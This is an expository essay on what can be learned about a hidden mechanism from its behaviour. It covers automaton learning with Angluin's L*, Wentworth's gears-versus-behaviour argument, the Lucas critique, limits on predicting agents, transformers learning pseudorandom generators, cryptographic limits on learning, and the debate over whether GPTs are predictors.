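A short revealing sequence exists, but the experimenter still has to find it. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row, while any wrong press sends it back to the start. The lock has only 21 states, but until it opens, it behaves exactly like a box that does nothing.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Each press can complete at most one of them, so in the worst case an experimenter needs more than a million presses, whatever the order. If the lock required 40 correct presses instead of 20, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and trying them all at one press per second would take 35,000 years. Adding one state to the lock doubles the work, and no method that only tries inputs can avoid this.

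As with the lamp that was on at only one switch setting, a learner that always predicts "closed" will almost never be wrong when someone presses buttons at random, but it will be wrong when someone who knows the combination enters it.

### Learning from a teacher's counterexamples

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, described a kind of help that overcomes this difficulty. The learner can still try any sequence of inputs and see the result, but it can also show a teacher a complete plan of the machine and ask whether it is right. If the plan is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample, a sequence of inputs on which the plan and the machine disagree. Computer scientists call a teacher who can answer both kinds of question a "minimally adequate teacher" (*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, 2025).

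Angluin's algorithm, known as L*, keeps a table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses the learner has considered, and each column for further presses to try after it. The entry records whether the lamp is on at the end. If two rows differ in any column, their sequences must have led to different states; otherwise the learner provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. It then draws a plan with one state for each distinct row.

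*Learning Nominal Automata* (2016) illustrates this with a small example. In our terms, a machine has two buttons, a and b, and a lamp that is on only when the presses since the last reset are exactly aa or exactly bb. The learner checks the lamp after no presses, after a, and after b, and finds it off each time. The learner's first plan therefore has one state, with the lamp off.

The teacher answers that the plan is wrong and gives the counterexample aa. Pressing nothing and pressing a have looked alike so far, but one more press of a turns on the lamp only in the second case, so they must lead to different states. The learner adds "then press a" as a column, fills in the new entries by testing, and draws a plan with three states, in which aa turns on the lamp and a wrong press goes back to the start.

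If the teacher then gives bb as a counterexample, the learner finds a fourth state in the same way. The new plan is still wrong because it has ab leading back to the start, so abaa turns on the lamp. In the real machine, no input after ab can turn on the lamp until the machine is reset. When the teacher gives abaa as a counterexample, the learner discovers this dead end, and its fourth plan has the correct five states.

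Every counterexample forces the learner to separate at least two states that it had treated as one, so a machine with n states takes at most n plans. Angluin proved that the total time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of these numbers. *Learning Universally Quantified Invariants of Linear Data Structures* (2013) notes that the method extends easily to Moore machines, which may have more than two outputs.

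The lock shows what the teacher contributes. The learner begins with a plan in which the lock never opens, and the teacher has to answer with a sequence that opens it, which saves the learner a million presses. If the teacher said only "wrong", giving verdict-only feedback on a whole theory, the learner would be almost as badly off as before, because each rejected plan would rule out just one combination. The teacher's corrections aren't enough alone, either. According to *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018), Angluin later proved that no polynomial-time method can learn the machine with only one of the two kinds of question.

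No such teacher exists in nature, because anyone who can check a plan against the machine must already know the machine. The usual substitute is to test each plan on random sequences. As with the random switch settings, a plan that passes enough of these tests is probably nearly right, but a plan in which the lock never opens would count as nearly right.

L* also needs a reset button, so that each test can begin from the same state. A stolen device may not have one. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes how Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed this requirement in 1993. Their method uses a "homing sequence", a series of inputs after which the experimenter can work out the machine's current state from its outputs. For Machine A, a single press is enough. The learner runs several copies of L*, one for each state where the homing sequence can end, and after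 each homing sequence it continues with the copy for the state the machine has reached.

### Three gears or five

Moore's experimenter tries to find the machine's design, but John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* starts with people who want only to predict the output. Hundreds of teams compete to predict how a wheel on one side of a box turns when somebody turns a crank on the other side. The organisers keep back 30% of the hundreds of thousands of measurements for the final test. The best teams combine their programs into one enormous statistical model, which predicts the wheel's motion very precisely.

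We can't learn from this model what is in the box. Wentworth compares a box with three gears to one with five that produces the same motion. In a row of gears, each turns the opposite way from its neighbour, so the last gear turns the same way as the first whenever the number of gears is odd. The gears in between don't affect the speed ratio, which depends only on the number of teeth on the first and last. If the speed ratio is the same in both boxes, we can't distinguish them by watching how the wheel turns with the crank.

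Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if opening the box could prove it wrong even though it had predicted all the outside behaviour correctly. "There are three gears" is such a model. So outside behaviour alone isn't enough to learn a gears-level model completely, and someone with such a model can learn from evidence that a purely statistical learner has no use for, such as an X-ray of the box or the factory's order for parts.

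He gives two cases in which the prize-winning program fails. In one, somebody replaces the hand on the crank with a motor. All the measurements were taken at speeds a person can manage, so the program has no basis for its predictions at higher speeds. In the other, the box has a switch on top that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever touched it. A person who has seen inside can tell what the switch will do, but the program will still predict that the wheel turns after the switch is thrown.

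These failures happened because the tests left out two inputs, the motor and the switch. They are everyday examples of Moore's second theorem, in which a machine passes every test so far and then does something new. A learner who had tried the switch would have known what it did without opening the box. The problem of the three and five gears is different, because no turning of the crank distinguishes those two boxes. A learner who only wants to predict the wheel doesn't need to know which one it has.

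Knowing the gears doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. A drawing of three gears implies that the wheel turns in the same ratio to the crank at any speed. At motor speed the teeth may break or the bearings may seize, and predicting that also requires knowing what the gears are made of. The learner needs to know the parts of the mechanism that matter under the new conditions, which may not have mattered before.

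Wentworth concedes that good prediction doesn't require gears if data are abundant and neither the inputs nor the system will change. His ideal example is Solomonoff's method, which eventually predicts as well as possible from behaviour alone. The concession matters because many generators stay the same for long periods, and looking inside them can be difficult or impossible.

### What Wolf's dice revealed

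We can still learn something about the inside of a box from its behaviour. If the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably contains no flywheel, or at most a small one. In Moore's terms, the learner has found that the machine doesn't use a memory. Wentworth also discusses a researcher who used prior knowledge to learn much more from behaviour.

In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. The dice were slightly unfair. Counting how often each face came up gives five independent frequencies for each die, since the sixth follows from the others. These frequencies are enough to bet on the dice, but they don't describe the dice physically.

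In 1979 the American physicist E. T. Jaynes asked what sort of dice would have produced these results. He knew that a die is roughly a cube, with 1 opposite 6, 2 opposite 5 and 3 opposite 4. The maker hollows out a pit for each spot, so the face with six spots is a little lighter than the face with one. A die tends to settle with a lighter face on top, so 6 should come up slightly too often and 1 slightly too rarely. Jaynes also guessed that the last cut in making a cube would be the hardest to get right, so one dimension might differ from the other two.

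Two defects accounted for all the bias that the data showed in Wolf's white die: the spots had shifted its centre of mass, and the distance between the 3 and the 4 differed from the other two dimensions. The model doesn't give the exact dimensions, but it predicts which one should differ, so anyone who found the die could check the prediction with calipers. A list of frequencies alone would give them no dimension to check.

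Jaynes succeeded because he started with a small set of candidate explanations, the faults that a die-maker is likely to produce. A die with a hidden magnet or a tiny computer could have given the same 20,000 results. We have no comparable reason to expect three gears rather than five.

### Prices, jobs and expectations

Wentworth's main real-world example is from economics, where the parts inside the generator are people who can change their minds. The economist Bill Phillips examined nearly a century of data and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists turned this into a relation between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve. It seemed to show that governments could reduce unemployment if they accepted higher inflation.

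In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that inflation could not keep unemployment low for long. Unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while, because firms see the prices of their goods rising before wages catch up. But once workers expect inflation, they ask for higher wages in advance, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

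Lucas generalised the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976. An economic model of the time was an equation that calculated next period's economy from the present one, the government's policy and some numbers estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by putting each one into the equation and keeping those numbers fixed. Lucas objected that the numbers summarise people's behaviour, which depends on their expectations. If people notice a new policy, their expectations will change, and so will the numbers.

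Consumer spending shows how this works. In the theory that Lucas used, people spend a share k of what they think their long-run income is. When their income changes, they have to judge how much of the change will last. His formula implies that an extra pound of income today raises spending today by

k(1 − βλ),

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight people give to the future, and λ measures how slowly they revise their estimate of lasting income. The best value of λ depends on how income behaves. If the typical lasting change is only a tenth as large as the typical passing fluctuation, λ is about 0.90, because most changes can be ignored. If the two are equally large, λ is about 0.38.

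With k = 0.9 and β = 0.95, people in the first situation spend 13 pence of the extra pound, and people in the second spend 57 pence. Suppose a government has always used one-year tax rebates and now wants to cut taxes permanently. An economist who measured the effect of the rebates accurately would get 13 pence, and would badly underestimate the effect of the permanent cut. More data from the rebate years would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

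Lucas praised the models' forecasting record and expected it to improve. But he noticed that forecasters were constantly re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors, which shouldn't have been necessary if the numbers in the equations were really fixed. A learner who keeps adjusting can follow a slowly changing generator from one quarter to the next. Lucas argued that this success is no evidence that the same equations can predict what would happen under a policy nobody has tried.

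### When the gears are wrong

Many economists responded by building models from the decisions of individual households and firms that look ahead and form sensible expectations. These models were supposed to keep working when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) tested this in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* and found that some of them were less stable than plain statistical models.

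*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999), an earlier version of the study, gives the details. In October 1979 the US central bank changed how it set interest rates to bring down inflation. Estrella and Fuhrer estimated three small models from data for 1966 to 1979 and used them to predict each quarter up to the end of 1997. One was a statistical model that used only past values of inflation, interest rates and output. The other two used equations derived from the behavior of forward-looking households and firms, and only one of these allowed unexplained shocks to persist for several quarters.

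The statistical model's predictions of inflation had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual figures before the change and 0.93 after it. The better of the two forward-looking models had correlations of 0.59 and 0.64, and the simpler one had negative correlations in both periods. For output relative to what the economy could sustain, the statistical model's correlations were above 0.9 in both periods, while neither forward-looking model's exceeded 0.25.

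Estrella and Fuhrer also tested whether each model's parameters had changed at the end of 1979. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance 35% of the time for the statistical model, 0.15% of the time for the better forward-looking model, and about one time in 100 trillion for the simpler one. But when they searched for the most likely date of a break instead of choosing one in advance, they found signs of a moderate change in the statistical model in 1983.

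There are two ways to reconcile this stability with Lucas's argument. The first, from *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, is that past shifts in policy were fairly small, and shifts of that size hardly affect the statistical relations in plausible forward-looking economies.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued instead that the tests were too weak. They simulated an economy in which Lucas's critique held by construction, and changed the central bank's policy by about as much as actual American policy had changed. Standard tests often failed to detect the resulting shift in the statistical relations. The new policy had also made the economy calmer, but the tests assumed that random disturbances were equally large before and after. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this difference, they found the breaks that Lucas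 predicted in both the simulated and the real American data.

The weakness of the tests may explain why the statistical model looked stable, but it doesn't explain why the forward-looking models failed the same tests and fitted the data poorly even before 1979. Wentworth's gearbox example makes relying on a mechanism look safer than it is, because we can see the gears. An economist can't see how households form expectations, so the mechanism in the model rests on an assumption that may be wrong. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that economists should test every model for stability before using it to choose a policy, and warned that a model that has survived past changes may still fail in the next one.

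### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Sometimes the generator is an agent, a person or program that chooses actions to achieve something. We may then be able to infer what it believes and wants from its behaviour, and use that to predict what it will do in other situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated the limits of this approach in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, that this model is right about the effects of its actions in the situations where we have watched it, and that it always chooses the action it expects to work best. These assumptions favour the observer, so the results are upper limits on what an observer can infer.

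The main example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Blood pressure, which can be higher or lower, also affects recovery. Of the five equally common types of patient, types 1 and 4 have the higher blood pressure and the others have the lower. Treatment X works for types 3 and 4, and Y works for types 1, 2 and 4, so a program that must give everyone the same treatment will choose Y.

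Now all the patients start taking a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at the higher level. We want to know which treatment the program will choose. The table shows two world models it might have. They agree about everything that has happened so far but differ about what would happen with the second drug.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | First model: X / Y | Second model: X / Y |
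|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | lower | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | lower | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | higher | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | lower | fails / works | works / fails |
| Patients who recover | | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

A program with the first model will choose Y, and one with the second will choose X. No record of a program's past decisions can show which model it has, even if the record is endless and contains no mistakes.

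Past data put some limits on the answer. Types 1 and 4 already had the higher blood pressure, so both models must be right about them. Y works for both types and X for only one, which gives Y a lead of 20 percentage points among all patients. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and nobody has seen them with the higher blood pressure. The program's estimate of Y's lead must lie between 20 − 60 = −40 points, if only X works for them, and 20 + 60 = 80 points, if only Y does. We could be sure of the program's choice only if the known lead were larger than the share of patients we knew nothing about.

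The range becomes wider if we relax the assumptions or know less about the change.

| What the observer can assume | Possible lead of Y over X, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The world model is exactly right about past situations, and everyone now has the higher blood pressure | −40 to 80 |
| The same, but the world model may be slightly wrong | −55 to 88 |
| The same as in the first row, but the program has its own idea of recovery, which agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases we count as recoveries | −64 to 82 |
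| The world model is exactly right about past situations, and blood pressure has changed for unknown reasons, with 90% of patients now at the higher level | −55 to 100 |
| The same, but nobody knows how blood pressure has changed | −100 to 100 |

The last row reflects a general theorem. If the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. The observer is then in the same position as Moore's experimenter with a completely unknown machine.

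Some questions about the program's beliefs stay open even if nothing changes. One is whether the program thinks that a particular patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues proved that the range of possible answers is always 100 points wide, so we can never infer from the program's behaviour whether it regards its decisions as fair. Its behaviour does narrow the range for a similar question, whether it thinks that another treatment would have helped the patient more.

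An observer can predict the agent better by watching it in several environments, especially ones where somebody has deliberately altered the factor that is going to change. Knowing part of the causal structure also helps. For example, if the observer and the program both have the information that a third measured factor accounts for any misleading association between blood pressure and recovery, the range in the first row narrows without any new observations of the program.

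## Pseudorandom number generators

A pseudorandom number generator is a procedure that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Programmers use these sequences in simulations, games and encryption. Anyone who knows the procedure and the seed can calculate the whole sequence in advance, but someone who knows neither may see no pattern in it.

The linear congruential generator is one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies the last number by a constant (the multiplier), adds another constant (the increment), divides the result by a third (the modulus), and keeps the remainder. Suppose the multiplier is 5, the increment is 3, the modulus is 16, and the seed, or starting number, is 7. Then 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16, so the next number is 6. The sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10.

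A learner who knows the form of the rule and the modulus, but not the multiplier a or the increment c, needs only three outputs. The step from 7 to 6 means 7a + c leaves a remainder of 6, and the step from 6 to 1 means 6a + c leaves a remainder of 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives a = 5. Then 35 + c must leave a remainder of 6, so c = 3.

If the learner doesn't know the modulus either, it needs six outputs. The differences between successive numbers are −1, −5, 7, 3 and −1. Each difference equals the previous one multiplied by a, plus or minus a multiple of the modulus. So for any three differences in a row, the product of the outer two minus the square of the middle one is a multiple of the modulus. Here the results are −32, −64 and −16. The modulus must divide all three and be larger than 11, which is one of the outputs, so it is 16.

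A learner who doesn't know the rule sees sixteen different numbers in no obvious order. Then 7 comes up again, the cycle repeats, and the learner can predict every later number from a lookup table. The wait is short with a modulus of 16. With a modulus of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, a well-chosen generator goes through every number below the modulus before it repeats, which takes 136 years at one number per second. A learner who knows the form and the modulus still needs only three outputs to predict the rest.

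This shortcut depends on full feedback. With verdict-only feedback and a modulus of 2³², even this learner would need more than two billion guesses on average to get one right.

The sequence is less random than it looks, though. Here is the whole cycle in two rows.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1–8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Outputs 9–16 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 |

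Each number differs by 8 from the one above or below it. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 3, 2, 1, 0. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four and the last three every eight. The final digits repeat at these intervals in any linear congruential generator that has a power-of-two modulus and goes through every number below it. A learner who knew this could predict the second row from the first without working out the multiplier 5 and the increment 3.

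### What transformers learned

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences like this. The network predicted each number from the ones before it, and training adjusted it towards the correct answer. In the largest experiments with a fixed modulus, the researchers combined 1,024 multipliers with 1,024 increments, which gave about a million sequences of 512 numbers each. They then tested the network, without further training, on multipliers and increments it had never seen, so it could learn about each new sequence only from the numbers it had been given so far.

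A single-layer network was enough for a modulus of 2,048. The researchers then trained two-layer networks for moduli up to 2³². Training for a modulus of 2³² took 22 hours on four specialised processors, and only one network in five reached 100% accuracy and stayed there. The number of outputs needed for perfect prediction grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus sixteen times as large required about twice as many outputs.

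The network was not given the form of the rule, but it was trained on a million sequences from generators of the same form. This training in effect gave it a family of candidate rules, which a learner with only one sequence would not have.

The networks first learned to predict sequences that repeat within the 512 numbers, by copying the number from one cycle earlier. Later, and quite suddenly, they learned to predict longer cycles and, at the same time, unseen generators. Networks trained only on short cycles never learned to predict unseen generators.

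Tao and colleagues also examined how the trained networks made their predictions. The network for modulus 2,048 received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its digits, but its internal representation grouped the numbers by their last one, two or more binary digits. To predict a number, it relied most on the number 2ᵏ steps earlier, for the largest k that the sequence so far allowed. Numbers that far apart share their last k binary digits, as in the two rows above. Accuracy therefore jumped each time the number of outputs reached a power of two. When the researchers blocked every connection except the strongest, the network still predicted the last k digits correctly but not the higher ones, for which it needed several weaker connections.

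Networks needed at least three layers to handle an unfamiliar modulus. One part of the network picked out the largest number so far as a rough estimate of the modulus. To check this, the researchers gave the network a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced that part's output with what it had produced for modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Other parts handled remainders for particular prime numbers. For a modulus of 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², disabling the part that handled remainders for 7 destroyed the predictions that depended on 7, while those for 2 and 3 stayed above chance.

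The networks found real properties of the generators, but they compared digits at set distances instead of multiplying and adding as the generators do. If the multiplier changed halfway through a sequence, a person who knew the rule could find the new multiplier from three outputs. A network would probably keep making errors for much longer, because it would still be using numbers from before the change.

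The Mersenne Twister, another common generator, computes each new number from just three earlier ones, 624, 623 and 227 places back. Anyone who has 624 outputs can predict the rest without the seed. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to predict the generator's outputs. The network's weights showed that it used the same three numbers, and the function it had learned matched the generator's formula.

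### Scrambled outputs

NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, uses a permuted congruential generator by default. The generator keeps a linear congruential sequence hidden and outputs a scrambled part of each number. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studied small versions of this generator. In one, the hidden number has sixteen binary digits, such as 0110010100001111. The generator compares the first half, 01100101, with the second half, 00001111, and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, giving 01101010. The first three digits of the hidden number, 011, are binary for 3, so the generator moves the last three digits of the result to the front and outputs 01001101, or 77.

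Networks trained on one type of scrambling predicted new sequences almost perfectly after 128 outputs. One network trained on several types at once was over 90% accurate after 512 outputs. In a separate test, the generator didn't scramble its numbers but revealed only the first bit of each 16-bit number. After about 256 outputs, the network predicted the next bit correctly 95% of the time.

Larger generators were much harder to predict. For the type of scrambling in the example, 90% accuracy required about ½√m outputs, where m is the modulus. That is 128 outputs for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest size tested. At m = 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch ended training with only 4% accuracy at the 640th output. A network first trained on a smaller generator, with a few of that generator's sequences kept in the later training data, reached 97%. The networks had learned to group outputs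 by their runs of zeros, so rotations of the same pattern, such as 00001111 and 00011110, fell into the same group. This grouping reflects the rotation in the generator's last step, and it works at every size.

NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the formula still held at that size, a network would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion, which would take 292 years to collect at a billion per second. In 2020, Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage published an attack that needs only 64 outputs and at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. It assumes the attacker knows the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling, none of which Tao and Barkeshli gave to their networks. Extending a formula from 2²² to 2¹²⁸ is guesswork, but the comparison gives some idea of how many fewer outputs are needed when the mechanism is known.

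### When the method is public

Cryptographers need generators that stay unpredictable even if everyone knows the method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which a secure generator stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no such algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

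Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a simple pseudorandom number generator in 1986. It squares the previous number, divides by a modulus and keeps the remainder, but outputs only the remainder's last binary digit. The modulus is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 11 × 23 = 253. From a seed of 3, the hidden numbers are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31 and 202, and the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

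With a modulus as small as 253 (11 × 23), a learner can try every possibility. If the seed is not a multiple of 11 or 23, only 55 hidden numbers can occur, so the halving algorithm makes at most five mistakes. With a modulus of 2,048 binary digits, the algorithm would still make fewer than 2,048 mistakes, but it would have to start with a list of more than 10⁶¹⁵ candidates, and there is no known shortcut. Later work proved that any efficient way to predict the next digit noticeably better than chance would also give an efficient way to find the modulus's two prime factors.

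The outputs soon contain enough information to determine all the later ones. Someone with the seed can compute those by repeated squaring, but a learner without it can't do the calculation.

### A box that nobody can learn

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali extended this idea from sequences to functions, which give an output for any input in any order. We can use their construction to build a lamp box with 128 switches. The builder picks a secret 128-bit key and a secure generator that stretches 128 bits into 256. The box runs the generator on the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first switch is down, or the right half if it is up. It then runs the generator on that half, uses the second switch to choose the next half, and repeats this for the remaining switches. The last bit of the final half determines whether the lamp is on.

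The key determines the lamp's state at all 2¹²⁸ settings, and the box can calculate any one of them in 128 steps. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that if the generator is secure, no efficient learner can distinguish this box from one with a lookup table filled by coin tosses, even if the learner knows the design and chooses every setting it tests. They called such functions pseudorandom. In the proof, they replaced the generator's outputs with truly random ones a step at a time. An efficient learner that could tell the original box from the fully random one could also detect at least one of these replacements, and so break the generator.

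If we know the design, there are only 2¹²⁸ candidate boxes, one for each key. The formula for random examples in "A box with ten switches" shows that 1,867 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence, so any key that fits them all would probably be accurate enough. Finding one by trying every key at a trillion per second could take ten billion billion years, and if the generator is secure, no other method is fast enough to be practical. Knowing the design therefore hardly helps, although it narrows the family as drastically as the hint that reduced 512 errors to ten for the odd-number box.

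### Limits on learning simple rules

This affects learning in general, because many ordinary families of rules include pseudorandom functions. *Algorithms and Lower Bounds for de Morgan Formulas of Low-Communication Leaf Gates* (2020) notes that such families cannot be learned in various standard settings. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found similar limits for surprisingly simple families. As *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) explains, they assumed that three problems are hard: breaking the RSA encryption system, factoring products of primes like those in the last example, and recognising which numbers are remainders of squares. They showed that it is then also hard to learn Boolean formulas, which combine inputs with "and", "or" and "not", or finite automata, which are machines like Moore's.

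In RSA, for example, we encrypt a number by raising it to a published power, dividing by a published product of two primes, and keeping the remainder. If the product is 33 and the power is 3, then 4 becomes 31 and 5 becomes 26. Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out that raising the encrypted number to the seventh power, and again keeping the remainder, gives back the original. When the product is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to recover the original efficiently without the primes.

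Suppose a learner must tell from an encrypted number whether the original was odd or even. Its examples would include "31, even" and "26, odd". A codebreaker can make as many examples as she likes without the private key, by choosing numbers and encrypting them. If a learner could generalise from them efficiently, she could use it to break RSA, because repeated odd-or-even answers are enough to recover the whole of an intercepted message.

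The rule the learner failed to find is short for anyone who has the key. Kearns and Valiant showed that a fairly small formula can express it if the examples also list certain powers of the encrypted number, which anyone can calculate. The learner is free to predict without finding this formula, but any efficient way of predicting whether the decrypted number is odd or even would break RSA. So if RSA is secure, behavioural understanding is out of reach here as well as mechanistic understanding.

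The result concerns the hardest rules in each family. The odd-number rules are also Boolean formulas, but they are easy to learn. The kind of access matters too. Kearns and Valiant's learner sees random examples, whereas Angluin's method for learning automata chooses its own tests and receives counterexamples. But Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later showed, under similar assumptions, that choosing tests doesn't make Boolean formulas efficiently learnable.

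Extra data can sometimes compensate for limited computing power. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* describes a problem in which a limited number of examples is enough to determine a good rule, but finding that rule from those examples is hard under a different assumption. With more examples, a learner can find the rule efficiently.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

These assumptions are unproven, and confidence in them comes from decades of failed attacks. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them partly to a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had heard the rumour and later struck out the comment. The paper Anthropic released on 30 November was not about factoring.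 In early December, Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reported that nobody had broken RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus.

Some smaller RSA keys have been broken or weakened. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI, Claude, to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in September 2026, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an attack on 1,024-bit RSA signatures that Google DeepMind's AI agents found. The attack is 1,600 times as efficient as the best earlier one and takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the modulus, though the attacker must control about half of the signed block. Breaking a use of RSA can therefore be much easier than factoring.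 But the assumptions are about how quickly the work grows as the numbers get longer, so breaking one size doesn't refute them.

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so a learner that had one could escape the limits that depend on factoring or RSA. In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs reported a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA in under a week, down from an earlier estimate of about 20 million. Machines at the time had at most a few thousand. As of December 2026, nobody had built a quantum computer that could do it.

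Other limits on learning depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used one such problem to show that regions bounded by many flat surfaces are hard to learn. Cryptographers had hoped that lattice problems would resist quantum computers too. Anthropic's November paper described a theoretical quantum attack on variants of two lattice-based encryption standards, and the company said this reduced its long-term confidence in the standards. The company found no faster attack for ordinary computers, so there is still good reason to believe the limits hold for learners that run on them.

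### Is predicting harder than generating?

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what somebody will write can take more intelligence than writing it, just as a codebreaker has a much harder job than the person who encrypted the message. He was answering a common argument that GPTs, a family of language models that learn to predict the next piece of a text, could never become more intelligent than the people whose writing they learned from.

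A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "10,403, 101, 103". The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest. Yudkowsky's other main example uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If a page gives the code before the text, the model has to reverse the function to predict the text, even though the writer only had to calculate the code.

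He also considered people who make mistakes or invent words. Someone who is asked for random words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance after hearing the first three words would have to know a great deal about the speaker. In the primes example, the product fully determines its factors, and the only difficulty is calculating them. Here, the first three words may not determine the fourth, in which case no amount of calculation would be enough to predict it with certainty.

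The order of the text also matters. In a reply, Tom Shlomi pointed out that a predictor that sees each step of a process in the order it happened doesn't need to do better than the process. If the page listed the primes before their product, the model would only have to multiply. But people often write down results before explaining how they got them.

Generating a plausible page is a different task from predicting a particular one. A program could generate matching pairs of codes and texts by choosing a text, calculating its code, and printing the code before the text. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that a model trained to predict would instead learn to print a random code followed by an unrelated text, because a text it chose in advance would almost never be the one on the page. Another participant noted that choosing the text first could help if the texts were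 easy enough to guess.

Even without any secrecy, linear congruential generators show a similar difference between implementing a known rule and learning to predict its outputs. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that somebody who knows the rule can build a one-layer transformer that runs it. Tao and colleagues' networks had to train on a great many sequences before they could predict new ones.

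Yudkowsky concluded that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human, so he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that GPTs are best seen as predictors and could become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task matters much when a model is far from perfect at it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an RSA-encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly requires breaking RSA, but winning a third of the games is unremarkable. Christiano thought it was probably much easier to predict text as well as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, than to match humans at what they do.

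He also asked whether a model predicts a person's words by working out the subject independently, or reaches good conclusions by copying the steps a person would take. The training task alone doesn't show which it does. One test is to ask the model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict what a person reasoning about the story step by step would write. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

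Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that Yudkowsky had compared a perfect score on one task with an ordinary human score on another. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting all text perfectly. Physicists who analyse particle collisions, for example, are predicting the readings of an enormous detector. Real learners have limited resources and spend them where they help most. Predicting lottery numbers would pay very well, but we can infer little from that about what people who try will learn.

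Kulveit added that the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors may be to repeat the process that causes them. If so, a good predictor might think in quite human ways. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant that human ability isn't enough to do the training task perfectly, and agreed that the broader comparison of tasks would be false. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the original wording was too strong for this meaning. Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker reading, in which the task still rewards improvement beyond human ability, as many other tasks do.

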